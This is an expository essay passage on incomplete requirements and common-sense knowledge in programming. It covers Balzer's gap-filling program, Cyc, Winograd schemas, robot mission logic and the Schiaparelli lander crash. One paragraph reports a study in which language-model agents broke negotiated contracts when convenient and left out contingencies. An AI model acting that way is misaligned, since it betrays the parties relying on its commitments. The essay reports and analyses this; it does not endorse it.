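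Rich and Waters wanted future systems to find conflicts and also to make reasonable assumptions about whatever the user had left out, rather than do the least that the wording allowed. The system should then tell the user what it had assumed. Their example was a program that reads a string of characters and returns its value as an octal number (base 8), or −1 if the string is not an octal number. This description leaves open what the program should do when the number is too large for the computer to store. In an imagined dialogue, the system points out that the largest number that can be stored is 32,767, and the user asks for −1 for anything larger. Later the user decides to allow minus signs, and the system warns that −1 could now be either an error or a correct answer.

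This conversation could go on for the life of the program. Users often start with a vague idea of what they want, learn more by trying early versions, and want something different a year later. Rich and Waters therefore expected automatic programming to resemble a vacuum cleaner more than a self-cleaning oven. The oven cleans itself at the push of a button, while a vacuum cleaner lets people get far more done than a broom does but still leaves them to clean the house. They also expected end users to become programmers of a kind, as people with large spreadsheets already had.

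### Contracts and good faith

People who believed in complete specifications often compared them to legal contracts. Rich and Waters replied that a contract works only if both parties make a good-faith effort towards a common end, because a party who wants to cheat can always find a way that doesn't break the letter of the agreement, however detailed it is and however trivial the matter. Rich and Waters thought a specification should be a way for colleagues to communicate. A programmer who is trying to build a decent cash machine doesn't need a clause requiring the screens to be legible.

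Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem for decades. Their ideal is a complete contingent contract, which fixes what someone will receive for every action in every possible state of the world. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete.

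They applied the theory to reward functions, the numerical scores that learning systems are built to maximise. Many of the reasons they list for leaving contracts incomplete also apply to the cash machine:

- The parties fail to think of a case, as the designers of the missile device did.
- Working out and writing down every term would cost more than it was worth, which is true of most receipts.
- An outsider could not check whether someone had kept to the term. No court could easily decide whether a programmer had made a reasonable effort to write readable code.
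- The parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, much as users do when they ask for a prototype.

Unlike the others, the last reason makes it better to leave a gap in the requirement even when someone could fill it today. A bank that settled the design of every screen before any customer had used one would probably get some of them wrong.

In human contracts, law and custom fill many of the gaps with implied terms. Someone hired to carry boxes understands that she shouldn't break things on the way, and that she needn't finish the job if the client locks her out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this as a type of common sense, but they add that courts, reputation and guilt help enforce it. Good faith therefore requires both knowing what the other party would want and having some reason to do it, and a machine could have either without the other.

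Recent evidence suggests that language models are good at working out what a text leaves unstated. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to work out its effect from the rest. In one case, based on a rapper's European tour, the artist slips, gets hurt and cancels a show, and readers must decide whether the agency still earns its commission. It does, because the hidden term withholds the commission only if the agency's own gross negligence caused the cancellation. With four answers to choose from, ordinary readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and the language models 88% of the time.

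The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. This roughly fits the idea that normal terms are domain knowledge and unusual ones are private requirements, although the models could evidently infer some of the unusual ones from the rest of the deal. Arbel and Hoffman point out that their test covers only terms the parties had agreed on. It shows little about gaps where the parties disagreed, or where they didn't want a court to decide.

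A model that can work out what a contract requires won't necessarily comply with it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) describes language-model agents that negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then had to carry them out. The agents left out contingencies they could easily have included, and they broke the contracts when it was convenient. This result doesn't carry over directly to a model writing software for a bank, because each agent stood to gain from breaking its contracts and the bank's model may have no such incentive.

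### A program that completed partial descriptions

A decade before the cash machine example, a group at the University of Southern California had built a prototype that filled gaps in specifications, to let experts who were not programmers describe what they wanted directly to a computer. In *Imprecise Program Specification*, Balzer (1975) assumed that the user is trying to be helpful and leaves something out only if it doesn't matter or has one obvious meaning. This is the same good faith as in the contract comparison, but here it is expected of the person who writes the specification. If the assumption holds, filling a gap should take only shallow reasoning.

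Balzer, Goldman and Wile (1977), in *Informality in Program Specifications*, had studied many specifications in ordinary English. The main difference from formal ones was that the English used partial descriptions, which readers completed from the context. Their program tried to do the same, and what it did next depended on how many valid readings it found:

- With no valid reading, the description was inconsistent with its context.
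- With one valid reading, the program adopted it.
- With several, the context was not enough, and the program had to ask the user.

One of their two worked examples came from the manual of a real system for distributing messages within an organisation. The system searches the text of each message for keywords that determine which offices receive copies. One office gets the message "for action" and others get it "for information". Before the search, the system replaces line feeds with spaces, deletes everything except letters, digits and spaces, and removes surplus spaces.

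The description had nine short statements, and turning it into a working program took about 61 decisions that the statements left open. In 22 places a reference was incomplete, in 18 an action lacked something it needed, and in 7 the order of events was missing. The rest were mostly mismatches between kinds of object. Three examples show what the program had to do:

- No statement mentions when to distribute a message. But the system processes messages "for automatic distribution assignment", so the purpose of assigning offices must be to make distribution possible. The program therefore put distribution after assignment.
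- "Replace all line feeds with spaces" doesn't specify where. Another statement requires editing the text portion of the message, so the program replaced the line feeds in that text, one at a time.
- The system assigns a keyword's offices to the message if they "have not already been assigned". Offices can be assigned either to messages or to keywords. If this meant keywords, the test would be pointless, because these offices come from a keyword and the answer would always be the same. The program rejected any test with a fixed answer, which left the message.

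Balzer, Goldman and Wile explain the method in *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding*. For each gap, the program listed possible completions, starting with the one closest to the context, and tried the first. It then ran the unfinished result on stand-ins for real data. If the result broke a rule about what makes a sensible program, the program went back to its most recent choice and tried the next completion on that list. One rule required every piece of data that a program produces to have some use. Another required the finished program to use every procedure that the user had described, because "if not, why bother to describe it".

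The program got all but one of the 61 decisions right. It mistakenly sent the offices the edited message, with the punctuation stripped out, instead of the original. Balzer and colleagues explained that the program kept no record of what an object had been like before a change, so it never included the original among its candidates. They thought such a record would be easy to add, but the program would still have needed a reason to choose the original. A person would choose it because somebody in each office has to read the message, an everyday fact that none of the nine statements mentions. The other decisions mostly didn't depend on such a fact, because the answer was somewhere in the text or followed from what makes a sensible program.

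An earlier version of the same example had another flaw. One statement made the number of copies "a function of" whether an office receives the message for action or for information. The program treated this as the only factor, but the writer meant that others could affect the number too. Both readings give a working program, so according to Balzer the only way to find the error was to watch what the program did.

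The group's second example was a schedule for sharing a satellite channel among several users. The program found that nothing determined the length of each transmission, and the original manual had the same omission. The program could detect this gap but had no way to fill it.

The score of 60 out of 61 should be discounted somewhat. A person had to put the English into brackets first, because the program couldn't parse it. By 1977 the program had handled only a few specifications of about a page each, and the group had adapted it to each of them. Balzer and colleagues warned readers not to assume that it would handle new examples of the same difficulty. Somebody also had to supply a description of the objects in each new domain, although the user could leave parts of that description informal too.

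### The case against informal input

Edsger Dijkstra, one of the most influential computer scientists of the time, thought that trying to program in ordinary language was a mistake. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he argued against the idea that it would make life easier by shifting work from people to machines. This idea assumes that the total amount of work is fixed, but people and machines also have to communicate, and a badly chosen language can increase the work for both.

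Dijkstra argued that formal symbols are a privilege and not a burden. Following their few simple rules prevents all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native languages. In his account, Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and progress came with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole, which let schoolchildren do what had once taken a genius. He thought ordinary language seems natural mostly because it makes it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

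The library database supports this, because the confusion over "book" went unnoticed in the English and came to light only when a program checked a formal version. But somebody has to produce the formal version, as Balzer and colleagues had already pointed out. Every specification starts out informal, so the choice is whether the informal version goes into the computer, where a program can help with it, or stays in somebody's head. Rich and Waters went further and considered informality essential, because it lets people start with a description that is almost right and correct it bit by bit.

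Formality also does little about omissions. Dijkstra was right that nonsense is easy to miss in English, and formal rules do expose statements that make no sense or contradict each other. But a formal specification of a cash machine could be consistent and still never require the machine to return the card.

The software engineer David Parnas made a more sceptical objection in 1985, during the debate over the American plan for a missile-defence system. In his view, "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the ones already available. In the 1940s the term meant a machine that punched the holes in a paper tape when the programmer typed a short code. Writing a specification that describes the steps to follow is itself programming. Parnas expected a program produced from a description of the result alone to be hopelessly inefficient,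 and people make mistakes in those specifications too. For missile defence, nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification. Parnas had also found that engineers often can't settle the requirements until they have a system to try out, which agrees with what Rich and Waters wrote about prototypes.

### Which of the claims still hold

Language models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, often from a few sentences of English. The three-way trade-off no longer holds, because a coding agent will accept a request from someone who can't program, on almost any subject, and can finish many tasks without help. Rich and Waters believed that conversing in natural language was far beyond artificial intelligence, and that no system would soon be an expert in every field. Both were fair descriptions of the technology in 1992. Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed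 in ordinary language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". He was right that they would be difficult to make, but millions of people now use them without training.

The claim about brevity has held up much better, and it helps explain why the trade-off disappeared. The cocktail party system was supposed to know only about programming, and nobody ever got one to work. The systems that do work learned about programming, accounting, banking and contracts from the same mass of text. In effect, the model does the work of the accounting expert and the systems analyst as well as the programmer, so the manager can still be brief.

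Requirements are still incomplete, but the gaps that matter have changed. A model can supply much of what a bank's security expert would have said about storing passwords. It can't deduce how much this bank would pay for a faster response, or what the bank will think of the screens once customers have used them. Coding agents can now ask clients questions, so Jackson's claim that only a human engineer can determine what a customer requires is no longer quite right, but the answers still have to come from the client.

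Parnas's description of automatic programming fits today's coding agents fairly well. People who direct them write instructions, test the results, find out what they forgot to mention and revise the instructions, much as programmers do. For large systems, the vacuum cleaner is still the better comparison, because the user has a lot of work left to do. For small programs, agents are now more or less like the self-cleaning oven, which needs only the push of a button.

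The advice to report assumptions matters more than it did in 1992. When people wrote all the code, a programmer eventually had to decide how to fill each gap in a specification, and might mention it to the client. A model can fill hundreds of these gaps in a few minutes without anyone knowing they were there. If someone asks for a library database, a current model will probably distinguish titles from copies without being told to. But it may also set a rule for what happens to a reader's loans when the reader leaves the university, and the library may not find out about the rule until someone leaves.

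## Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

In the 1970s and 1980s, programs called expert systems applied a specialist's rules of thumb to narrow problems, and some did it well. MYCIN, for example, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. But an expert system could fail absurdly on anything its rules didn't cover, a weakness researchers call brittleness. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist then at Stanford, collected examples. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) retells one in which a user describes a rusty 1969 Chevrolet to a program that diagnoses skin diseases. The program asks about spots. The user answers that they are reddish-brown and no more common on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program concludes that the patient has measles. In another, a program approves a car loan for an eighteen-year-old with twenty years in the same job.

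The skin program's rules work only if the patient is alive. Nobody had written that condition down, because no doctor would think of examining a car. Lenat believed that nearly all software had gaps of this kind and that the popular remedies would not fix them. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) listed machine learning, language understanding and automatic programming as elegant ideas that had trouble growing beyond small problems because they lacked knowledge of the world. To get that knowledge by reading, a program would already need it, because writers leave out facts that are too obvious to publish. For example, readers need such facts to tell that "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

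Lenat decided that people would have to write common-sense facts down by hand. In 1984 he started Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He expected that after about a million hand-written facts, the program would be able to learn the rest by reading, and he compared the plan to priming a pump. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, recalled that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd began "knowing we had little chance of success".

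### What the team wrote down

The team originally planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but soon realised that it needed the knowledge the articles left out. To understand that someone assassinated President Lincoln, a reader has to know that a president must be alive, that nobody can assassinate a chair, and that Lincoln was no longer president two months later. Cyc also includes the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

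To find such facts, the staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Here "its" refers to the horse, but it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". To work this out, Cyc needs to know that horses have heads, and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff then made each fact as general as they could while keeping it normally true. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads", and they added that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it.

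General rules greatly reduced the number of statements the team had to write. To specify which of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing don't overlap, they would have needed roughly a hundred million statements such as "no moose is a mouse". Instead, they gave Cyc the biologists' classification and one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

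People noticed some gaps only when the program got something wrong. Early on, it concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

### From six rules to a smile

Staff wrote each fact as an assertion in CycL, a logical language much richer than the one McCarthy used for the trip to the airport. CycL can also express beliefs, wishes and statements about other statements. The assertion that people love their children looks like this:

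∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y))

In words, any person who has a child loves that child. Lenat and Marcus use it in a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Nothing in the description mentions a smile, but six stored rules lead to one:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children.
2. People love their children.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did.
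4. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

The first two rules imply that the parent loves the girl, and the third implies that the parent knows she has walked. The description states that she had never walked before, so her walking is an accomplishment under the fourth rule. The fifth rule then implies that the parent is happy, and the sixth that the parent smiles. The program actually works in reverse, by assuming that the parent is not smiling and deriving a contradiction. It can print the whole chain as its answer to "why?"

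All six rules are defaults, like McCarthy's rule that the boat works. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time, so a long chain of sensible steps can lead to a wrong conclusion. Cyc mostly avoids such percentages because nobody knows them. Instead, it compares the arguments for and against a conclusion and usually uses the more specific argument. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in one town speak Basque. If Fred lives in that town, Cyc concludes that he speaks Basque.

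### Microtheories

The statements "Dracula is a vampire" and "vampires don't exist" contradict each other, though the first is true in stories and the second is true in the real world. With millions of assertions, Cyc was bound to contain many such contradictions. Its developers therefore put each assertion into a microtheory, a named context with its own assumptions. Assertions in the same microtheory have to agree with each other, but they can contradict assertions elsewhere.

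A microtheory also saves repetition. The one for normal physical conditions assumes ordinary temperatures and pressures, so the assertion that fluorine is a gas doesn't have to include them. Others cover weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories.

When the program carries an assertion from one context to another, it has to bring along any assumptions that the two don't share. "You can see people's noses but not their hearts" depends on the assumptions that the lights are on and that nobody is having heart surgery. Microtheories make the qualification problem more manageable because a thousand assertions can share one list of conditions, though somebody still has to write that list.

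Cyc also had a speed problem, because a general method for reasoning in a language as rich as CycL is too slow to be practical. The team therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. One balances chemical equations. Another stores in advance which places lie inside which others, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had about 20 of these reasoners by 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. They then turned it off, which sometimes made Cyc a little faster and had no other effect.

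### Thirty million rules

A 1990 progress report, *Cyc*, described a planned knowledge base of about 100 million assertions. By 1995 the team had entered about a million in roughly 100 person-years, and Lenat had high hopes that Cyc would learn by reading within the next decade. By 2002 the project had used about 600 person-years and $60 million. Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, *Cyc*, gives totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

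That comes to about $7 a rule. It also means the team added roughly 15,000 rules per person-year after 1995, compared with 10,000 before. Cyc never began to teach itself. If it had, the rate should have risen far more.

Cyc found paying customers. A prototype from the 1990s checked personnel records for impossible entries, such as a start date earlier than the employee's date of birth. American military and intelligence agencies paid for a large share of the work, including a database on terrorism that ran from 2004 to 2008. One scenario Cyc generated for an attack on the Hoover Dam involved 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives.

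Cyc's best-documented use was at the Cleveland Clinic, where it turned doctors' questions into database searches. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example of finding patients who had bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation on the sac around the heart. According to Lenat, the clinic's system needed about 120,000 new assertions, but 95% of those it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. This is the best evidence that general knowledge can be reused from one job to the next. The new assertions also show how much domain knowledge a program still needs, even though Lenat considered Cyc more or less done by 2016. He said that most of what remained to be added belonged to particular fields, such as finance or oncology.

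Outsiders found any of this very hard to judge. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to the approach, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, withdrew the small public version of Cyc in 2017. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, fully agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but thought the experiment had shown that logic alone was not enough. Liu is harsher, concluding that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

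### Dreyfus: common sense as skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, thought that no number of assertions would be enough. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he argued that common sense is mostly skill rather than a set of facts, and that people acquire it by having bodies and coping with things. People sit on kitchen chairs, bar stools and deckchairs without consulting a definition of a chair. In one of his examples, a girl called Mary sees a dog in a window and wants it. A program with facts about dogs, windows and girls might work out that "it" is the dog. But if Mary presses her nose up against it, "it" is the window, and Dreyfus thought that readers know this because they can imagine being in her place.

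He also pointed out that people usually get quicker at seeing what matters as they learn more about a subject, while a program with more facts has more to search through.

Lenat considered the emphasis on bodies a kind of mysticism. His counterexample was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, had never learned to use her hands, and knew about the world largely from books read to her. Yet she had plenty of common sense. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings and a body that moved around in the world.

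Each of them was partly right. The fate of Cyc's theorem prover suggests that the point about searching was a good one, and Lenat and Marcus concede that words may not be able to convey how to use a can opener. But language models have never pressed a nose against anything, and they have no trouble with either sentence about Mary. Understanding a text, at least, turned out to require neither a body nor a list of assertions, though that may not hold for using a can opener.

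### Volunteers, and a test with pronouns

Cyc's trained staff were expensive, so other projects asked the public for facts. Open Mind Common Sense, which started at MIT in 1999, let anyone type them in ordinary English rather than logic, and more than 15,000 people contributed over a million. Its companion, ConceptNet, reduced such sentences to pairs of phrases with a standard relation between them. For example, a cake tin is "used for" making cakes, and a refrigerator is "located near" an oven. But these pairs had no microtheories or exceptions attached, so a program could not safely chain many of them together.

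Meanwhile researchers needed a way to tell whether any of these systems had common sense. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators, which Terry Winograd had first used in a slightly different form in 1972. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so choosing correctly requires some knowledge of trophies, suitcases and fitting. Schema writers were also supposed to avoid giveaways. In "The racing car overtook the school bus because it was going so fast", a program could pick the car merely because "racing" and "fast" often occur together.

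In a 2016 contest, the best entry got 58% right, when guessing would have given about 45%. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google tried a simple method with language models. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn ("the trophy is too big", "the suitcase is too big") and chose the version the model rated more probable. This got about 64%. Larger models did better, and in 2019 a model given extra training on tens of thousands of similar sentences reached 90%, close to what people score.

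Lenat had written in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve such pronouns, which was true of the methods he knew. A large neural network learns much more from text than which words occur together, and it can learn things that nobody has stated. For example, reference books don't state that dead people stay dead, but in millions of biographies and news stories people do nothing after they die, and a network trained to predict such texts will predict them better if it learns this.

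Passing the test proved less than its inventors had hoped. Some schemas contained clues that gave away the answer, and many had been on the web for years, so they could have been in the models' training text. A schema also tells the program which question to answer and offers two choices, whereas someone emptying a dishwasher has to notice unprompted that there is a question about the bowl. Language models can still fail to notice such a question even when they have the relevant fact.

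### A model writes the collection

By 2021 a language model could write the kind of common-sense collection that had taken volunteers and paid workers years. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, Peter West and colleagues compared a model's collection with ATOMIC, a human-written set of everyday events with short notes about their causes and effects. For example, someone who goes for a run probably wanted to get fit, needed to put on shoes first, and will be tired afterwards. West and colleagues showed GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, a few examples and had it produce millions more. They then asked people to judge samples from both collections.

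| Collection | Size | Share that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| Written by GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The filter was a small model that West and colleagues trained on about 10,000 human judgements of what GPT-3 had written. People still contributed, but they only had to recognise good statements, which is much easier than thinking them up. A far smaller model trained on the filtered collection then made better inferences of this kind than GPT-3.

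The statements are much simpler than Cyc's. They are short English phrases with no proofs and no record of the contexts where they hold, so the experiment didn't reproduce what Cyc's staff had built. But it largely removed the reason for paying people to write down everyday facts, because most programs can use a model instead if it can produce those facts on request.

### The case for keeping explicit knowledge

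Lenat and Marcus published their defence of explicit knowledge in July 2023, a month before Lenat died. They wanted to combine Cyc with language models, which they considered fluent but unreliable. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Cyc could check a model's statements against its own reasoning, or generate millions of obvious truths for models to learn from. Models could also translate English into CycL. GPT-3 had translated a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked impressive at first, but the Cyc team then noticed that the translation had the date, rather than a person, touching the object.

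Much of this evidence is out of date, since current models rarely contradict themselves about Romeo and are far better at writing formal languages. The argument about explanations has lasted better. When Cyc reaches a conclusion, it can list every assertion it used and where each came from. If a hospital changes a rule about doses, someone can edit one assertion in Cyc and find the conclusions that depended on it, but a trained network doesn't store the rule as a sentence that someone could edit.

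An older project with the Cleveland Clinic suggests how the two could work together. Statistical methods had found many links between patients' mutations and their diseases, most of them spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for instance from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. Such a chain often predicted something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patients' records to help them accept or reject the link.

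Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model but didn't report a trial of the combination, and Cyc's secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to run one. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts their diagnosis of language models but describes Cyc as proprietary, complex and only lukewarmly received outside the company. It recommends a much smaller reasoner called s(CASP), a relative of the answer set solvers that came out of the work on the frame problem, and presents applications, including a chatbot. These applications show that a language model can be combined with a commonsense reasoner without 2,000 person-years of labour. To find out how much the explicit rules add, someone would have to give the same language model the same tasks with and without them.

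## The patrol robot and the Mars lander: requirements written in logic

Cyc's staff used logic to describe the world. Engineers also use it to state what a machine has to do. Such a statement is called a formal specification, and it is written in a mathematical language so that a computer can check a program against it. A formula has only one meaning, which avoids the ambiguity of English, but somebody still has to choose which formula to write.

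*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) shows that even a short instruction can be read in several ways. "The robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" leaves open whether the order matters and whether one visit is enough.

### One instruction, four formulas

Robotics engineers often write such instructions in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. It treats the robot's behaviour as an endless sequence of moments. Let k mean that the robot is in the kitchen, and o that it is in the office. At any moment each of these is either true or false. Three operators are enough here:

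- F k ("eventually k") means that the robot is in the kitchen now or at some later moment.
- G k ("always k") means that it is in the kitchen now and at every later moment.
- ¬o U k ("not o until k") means that the robot gets to the kitchen at some point and stays out of the office until then.

Engineers can also nest the operators. G F k means that at every moment the robot is either in the kitchen or still has a visit ahead of it, so it keeps coming back for ever. Here are four readings of the instruction, each with a route that satisfies the formula and would still annoy the owner:

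| Reading | Formula | Annoying route |
|---|---|---|
| Both rooms, in any order | F k ∧ F o | Three years on the charger, then the office, then the kitchen |
| The office at some time after the kitchen | F(k ∧ F o) | Office, kitchen, office |
| The kitchen before any visit to the office | F(k ∧ F o) ∧ (¬o U k) | In and out of the kitchen forty times, then the office |
| Both rooms, again and again | G F k ∧ G F o | One round, a day's wait, another round, two days' wait, then four days, then eight |

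"Eventually" has no deadline, so no amount of waiting proves that the robot has disobeyed, because it could still go later. Menghi and colleagues left time limits out of their work, although other temporal logics can express them.

Menghi and colleagues give F(k ∧ F o) as a formula that an expert might write for "first the kitchen, then the office". It requires the robot to visit the office after the kitchen but doesn't forbid an earlier visit to the office. If the robot was supposed to have its wheels cleaned in the kitchen first, that earlier visit would dirty the office carpet. Adding ¬o U k keeps the robot out of the office until it has reached the kitchen. A longer formula would also stop it from returning to the kitchen before it has been to the office.

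None of these formulas covers the sleeping baby or the wet floor in the hall. A planner, the program that searches for a route satisfying the formula, can use any move that its map allows and the formula doesn't forbid. McCarthy's rowboat program had the opposite problem, because it could not conclude that the boat would get across until somebody had dealt with every possible leak.

### A catalogue of missions

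Few robot owners will learn temporal logic, and engineers who know it make mistakes. Menghi and colleagues therefore compiled a catalogue of 22 patterns. Each has a name, a description in English, a formula with blanks for the rooms, and notes on how it differs from similar patterns. The kitchen-first reading is an "ordered visit", and going back again and again is "patrolling". "Fair patrolling" also keeps the robot from visiting one room much more often than another. Other patterns cover things to avoid, such as cleaning the same room more than three times, and reactions, such as reading a gauge when the robot reaches it.

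To build the catalogue, the team selected 306 papers from five years of four leading robotics journals and conferences, and collected 245 mission requirements written in English. Two researchers labelled the requirements with keywords. The team then merged keywords for the same problem, such as "visit" and "reach", and arranged the results in a tree. An engineer using their tool, PsALM, picks patterns from the tree and joins them with "and" and "or", and the tool writes the formula.

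The team checked the formulas in two ways and found no errors. They translated each pattern's English description into a second notation and used a program to confirm that the two versions allowed the same behaviour. Both versions could have contained the same misunderstanding, so the team also combined patterns into ten missions, planned them on twelve random floor plans and watched what a simulated robot did.

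They then tried the catalogue on 436 English requirements from existing robot applications. Two of the researchers independently chose patterns for each one:

| Outcome | Requirements |
|---|---|
| The patterns could not express it | 66 |
| At least one researcher found it ambiguous | 102 |
| Neither found it ambiguous, but they chose different patterns | 156 |
| Both chose the same patterns | 112 |

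Menghi and colleagues emphasise that the catalogue could express 370 of the requirements, or about 85%. But the two researchers, who had both helped to build the catalogue, agreed on only 112 of those 370. In 156 cases, both thought the requirement was clear but understood it differently. Some of these differences may be harmless, because the comparison covered the patterns they picked, not the routes those patterns allow. Still, a reader who sees only one meaning in an instruction has no reason to ask about it.

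The team also compared the catalogue with 1,251 formulas that other engineers had already written, and it covered 92% of them. That figure is flattering, because 442 of the matches came from patterns the team added after looking at these same formulas.

Whether the owner wants one visit or a nightly patrol is a private requirement, and the catalogue's list of options is a good way to find it out. The list helps less with requirements the owner hasn't thought of. The avoidance patterns could keep the robot out of the baby's room, but only if somebody thinks to exclude it. A robot directed by a language model doesn't need anyone to pick a pattern, but the sentence it receives can still be read in all these ways.

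### The lander that was below ground

On 19 October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) lost Schiaparelli, a lander built to rehearse a landing on Mars for a later mission. The agency's inspector general chaired the inquiry and wrote the public version of its report. In it, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, reconstructs the descent almost second by second:

- **14:45:23.** The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing beneath it. A sensor that measures rotation reached the top of its range and raised a flag to show that it was saturated. As long as the flag stayed up, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate. In fact it was swinging to and fro. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate of which way the lander was pointing was wrong by about 165 degrees, so that it seemed to be almost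 upside down. The real swinging soon died away to less than 3 degrees.
- **14:46:19.** The radar came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To turn this distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle between the radar's direction and the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become an altitude of about −3.9 km.
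- **14:46:46.** The software had been comparing the radar with the rotation sensor and had found that they disagreed. After more than five seconds of disagreement it started using the radar anyway, since the lander could not land without it.
- **14:46:49.** The software had to release the parachute once the altitude was below a certain limit. A negative altitude is below any such limit, so it released the parachute.
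- **14:46:51.** The braking thrusters fired. The software had to turn them off when the lander's energy, from its height and speed together, was low enough. The large negative height made the total negative, and the thrusters went off after three seconds, the shortest burn possible. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they should have fired for 30.
- **14:47:28.** The lander hit the ground at about 540 km/h after falling from a height of 3.7 km. On the way down it had already switched on the equipment it was meant to use on the surface.

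The inquiry's software specialists concluded that the software had performed as expected. They found one incomplete requirement, about the direction of rotation during saturation, but later tests showed that it made no difference. Someone could therefore have proved that the software met its specification, and the lander would still have crashed.

Several kinds of information were missing. The saturation flag stayed up for much longer than the 15 milliseconds the engineers believed, and nobody had measured it when the sensor was delivered. If it had stayed up for only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have worked. Common sense could not have revealed the actual duration, which had to come from the supplier or from a test. The simulations also left out the way a parachute pulses when it opens at supersonic speed. This was domain knowledge, which NASA's parachute specialists had from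 earlier missions.

But any adult knows that something still falling through the air is not 4 km underground. The software contained no check on whether the altitude was plausible. Nor did it use the fact that a lander with its radar pointing at the sky would get no echo from the ground. The inquiry recommended several checks for future missions, including these:

- The altitude cannot be negative.
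- It cannot change from 3.7 km to a negative number in one second.
- The lander cannot accelerate downwards faster than gravity would make it.

Even the first of these takes some care to write down, because "altitude" has to mean height above the ground. Mapmakers measure heights on Mars from a reference level, and the plain where Schiaparelli was meant to land lies below it, so a negative altitude would have been correct by their definition.

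Software also needs instructions for what to do when a check finds a problem. The lander's software did detect that its sensors disagreed, but its designers had assumed that any disagreement would be the radar's fault and had not programmed it to consider any other cause. The inquiry thought that the software could have used the radar to work out roughly which way was down, and that the lander might then have landed safely. Somebody would have had to write that procedure before launch, because a falling lander cannot stop and wait for advice.

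### The bottleneck argument

Three months before the crash, Kristin Yvonne Rozier of Iowa State University gave a talk about this kind of check. *Specification*, the paper based on the talk, recommends that aircraft and spacecraft constantly test their own readings. Each reading should stay within the sensor's range and change at a believable rate, and related sensors should agree. For example, readings that show an aircraft dropping faster than free fall must come from a faulty sensor. In slides for a later version of the talk, also called *Specification*, Rozier (2017) lists the checks that Schiaparelli lacked and concludes that they could have prevented the crash. They might have done so if combined with a backup procedure.

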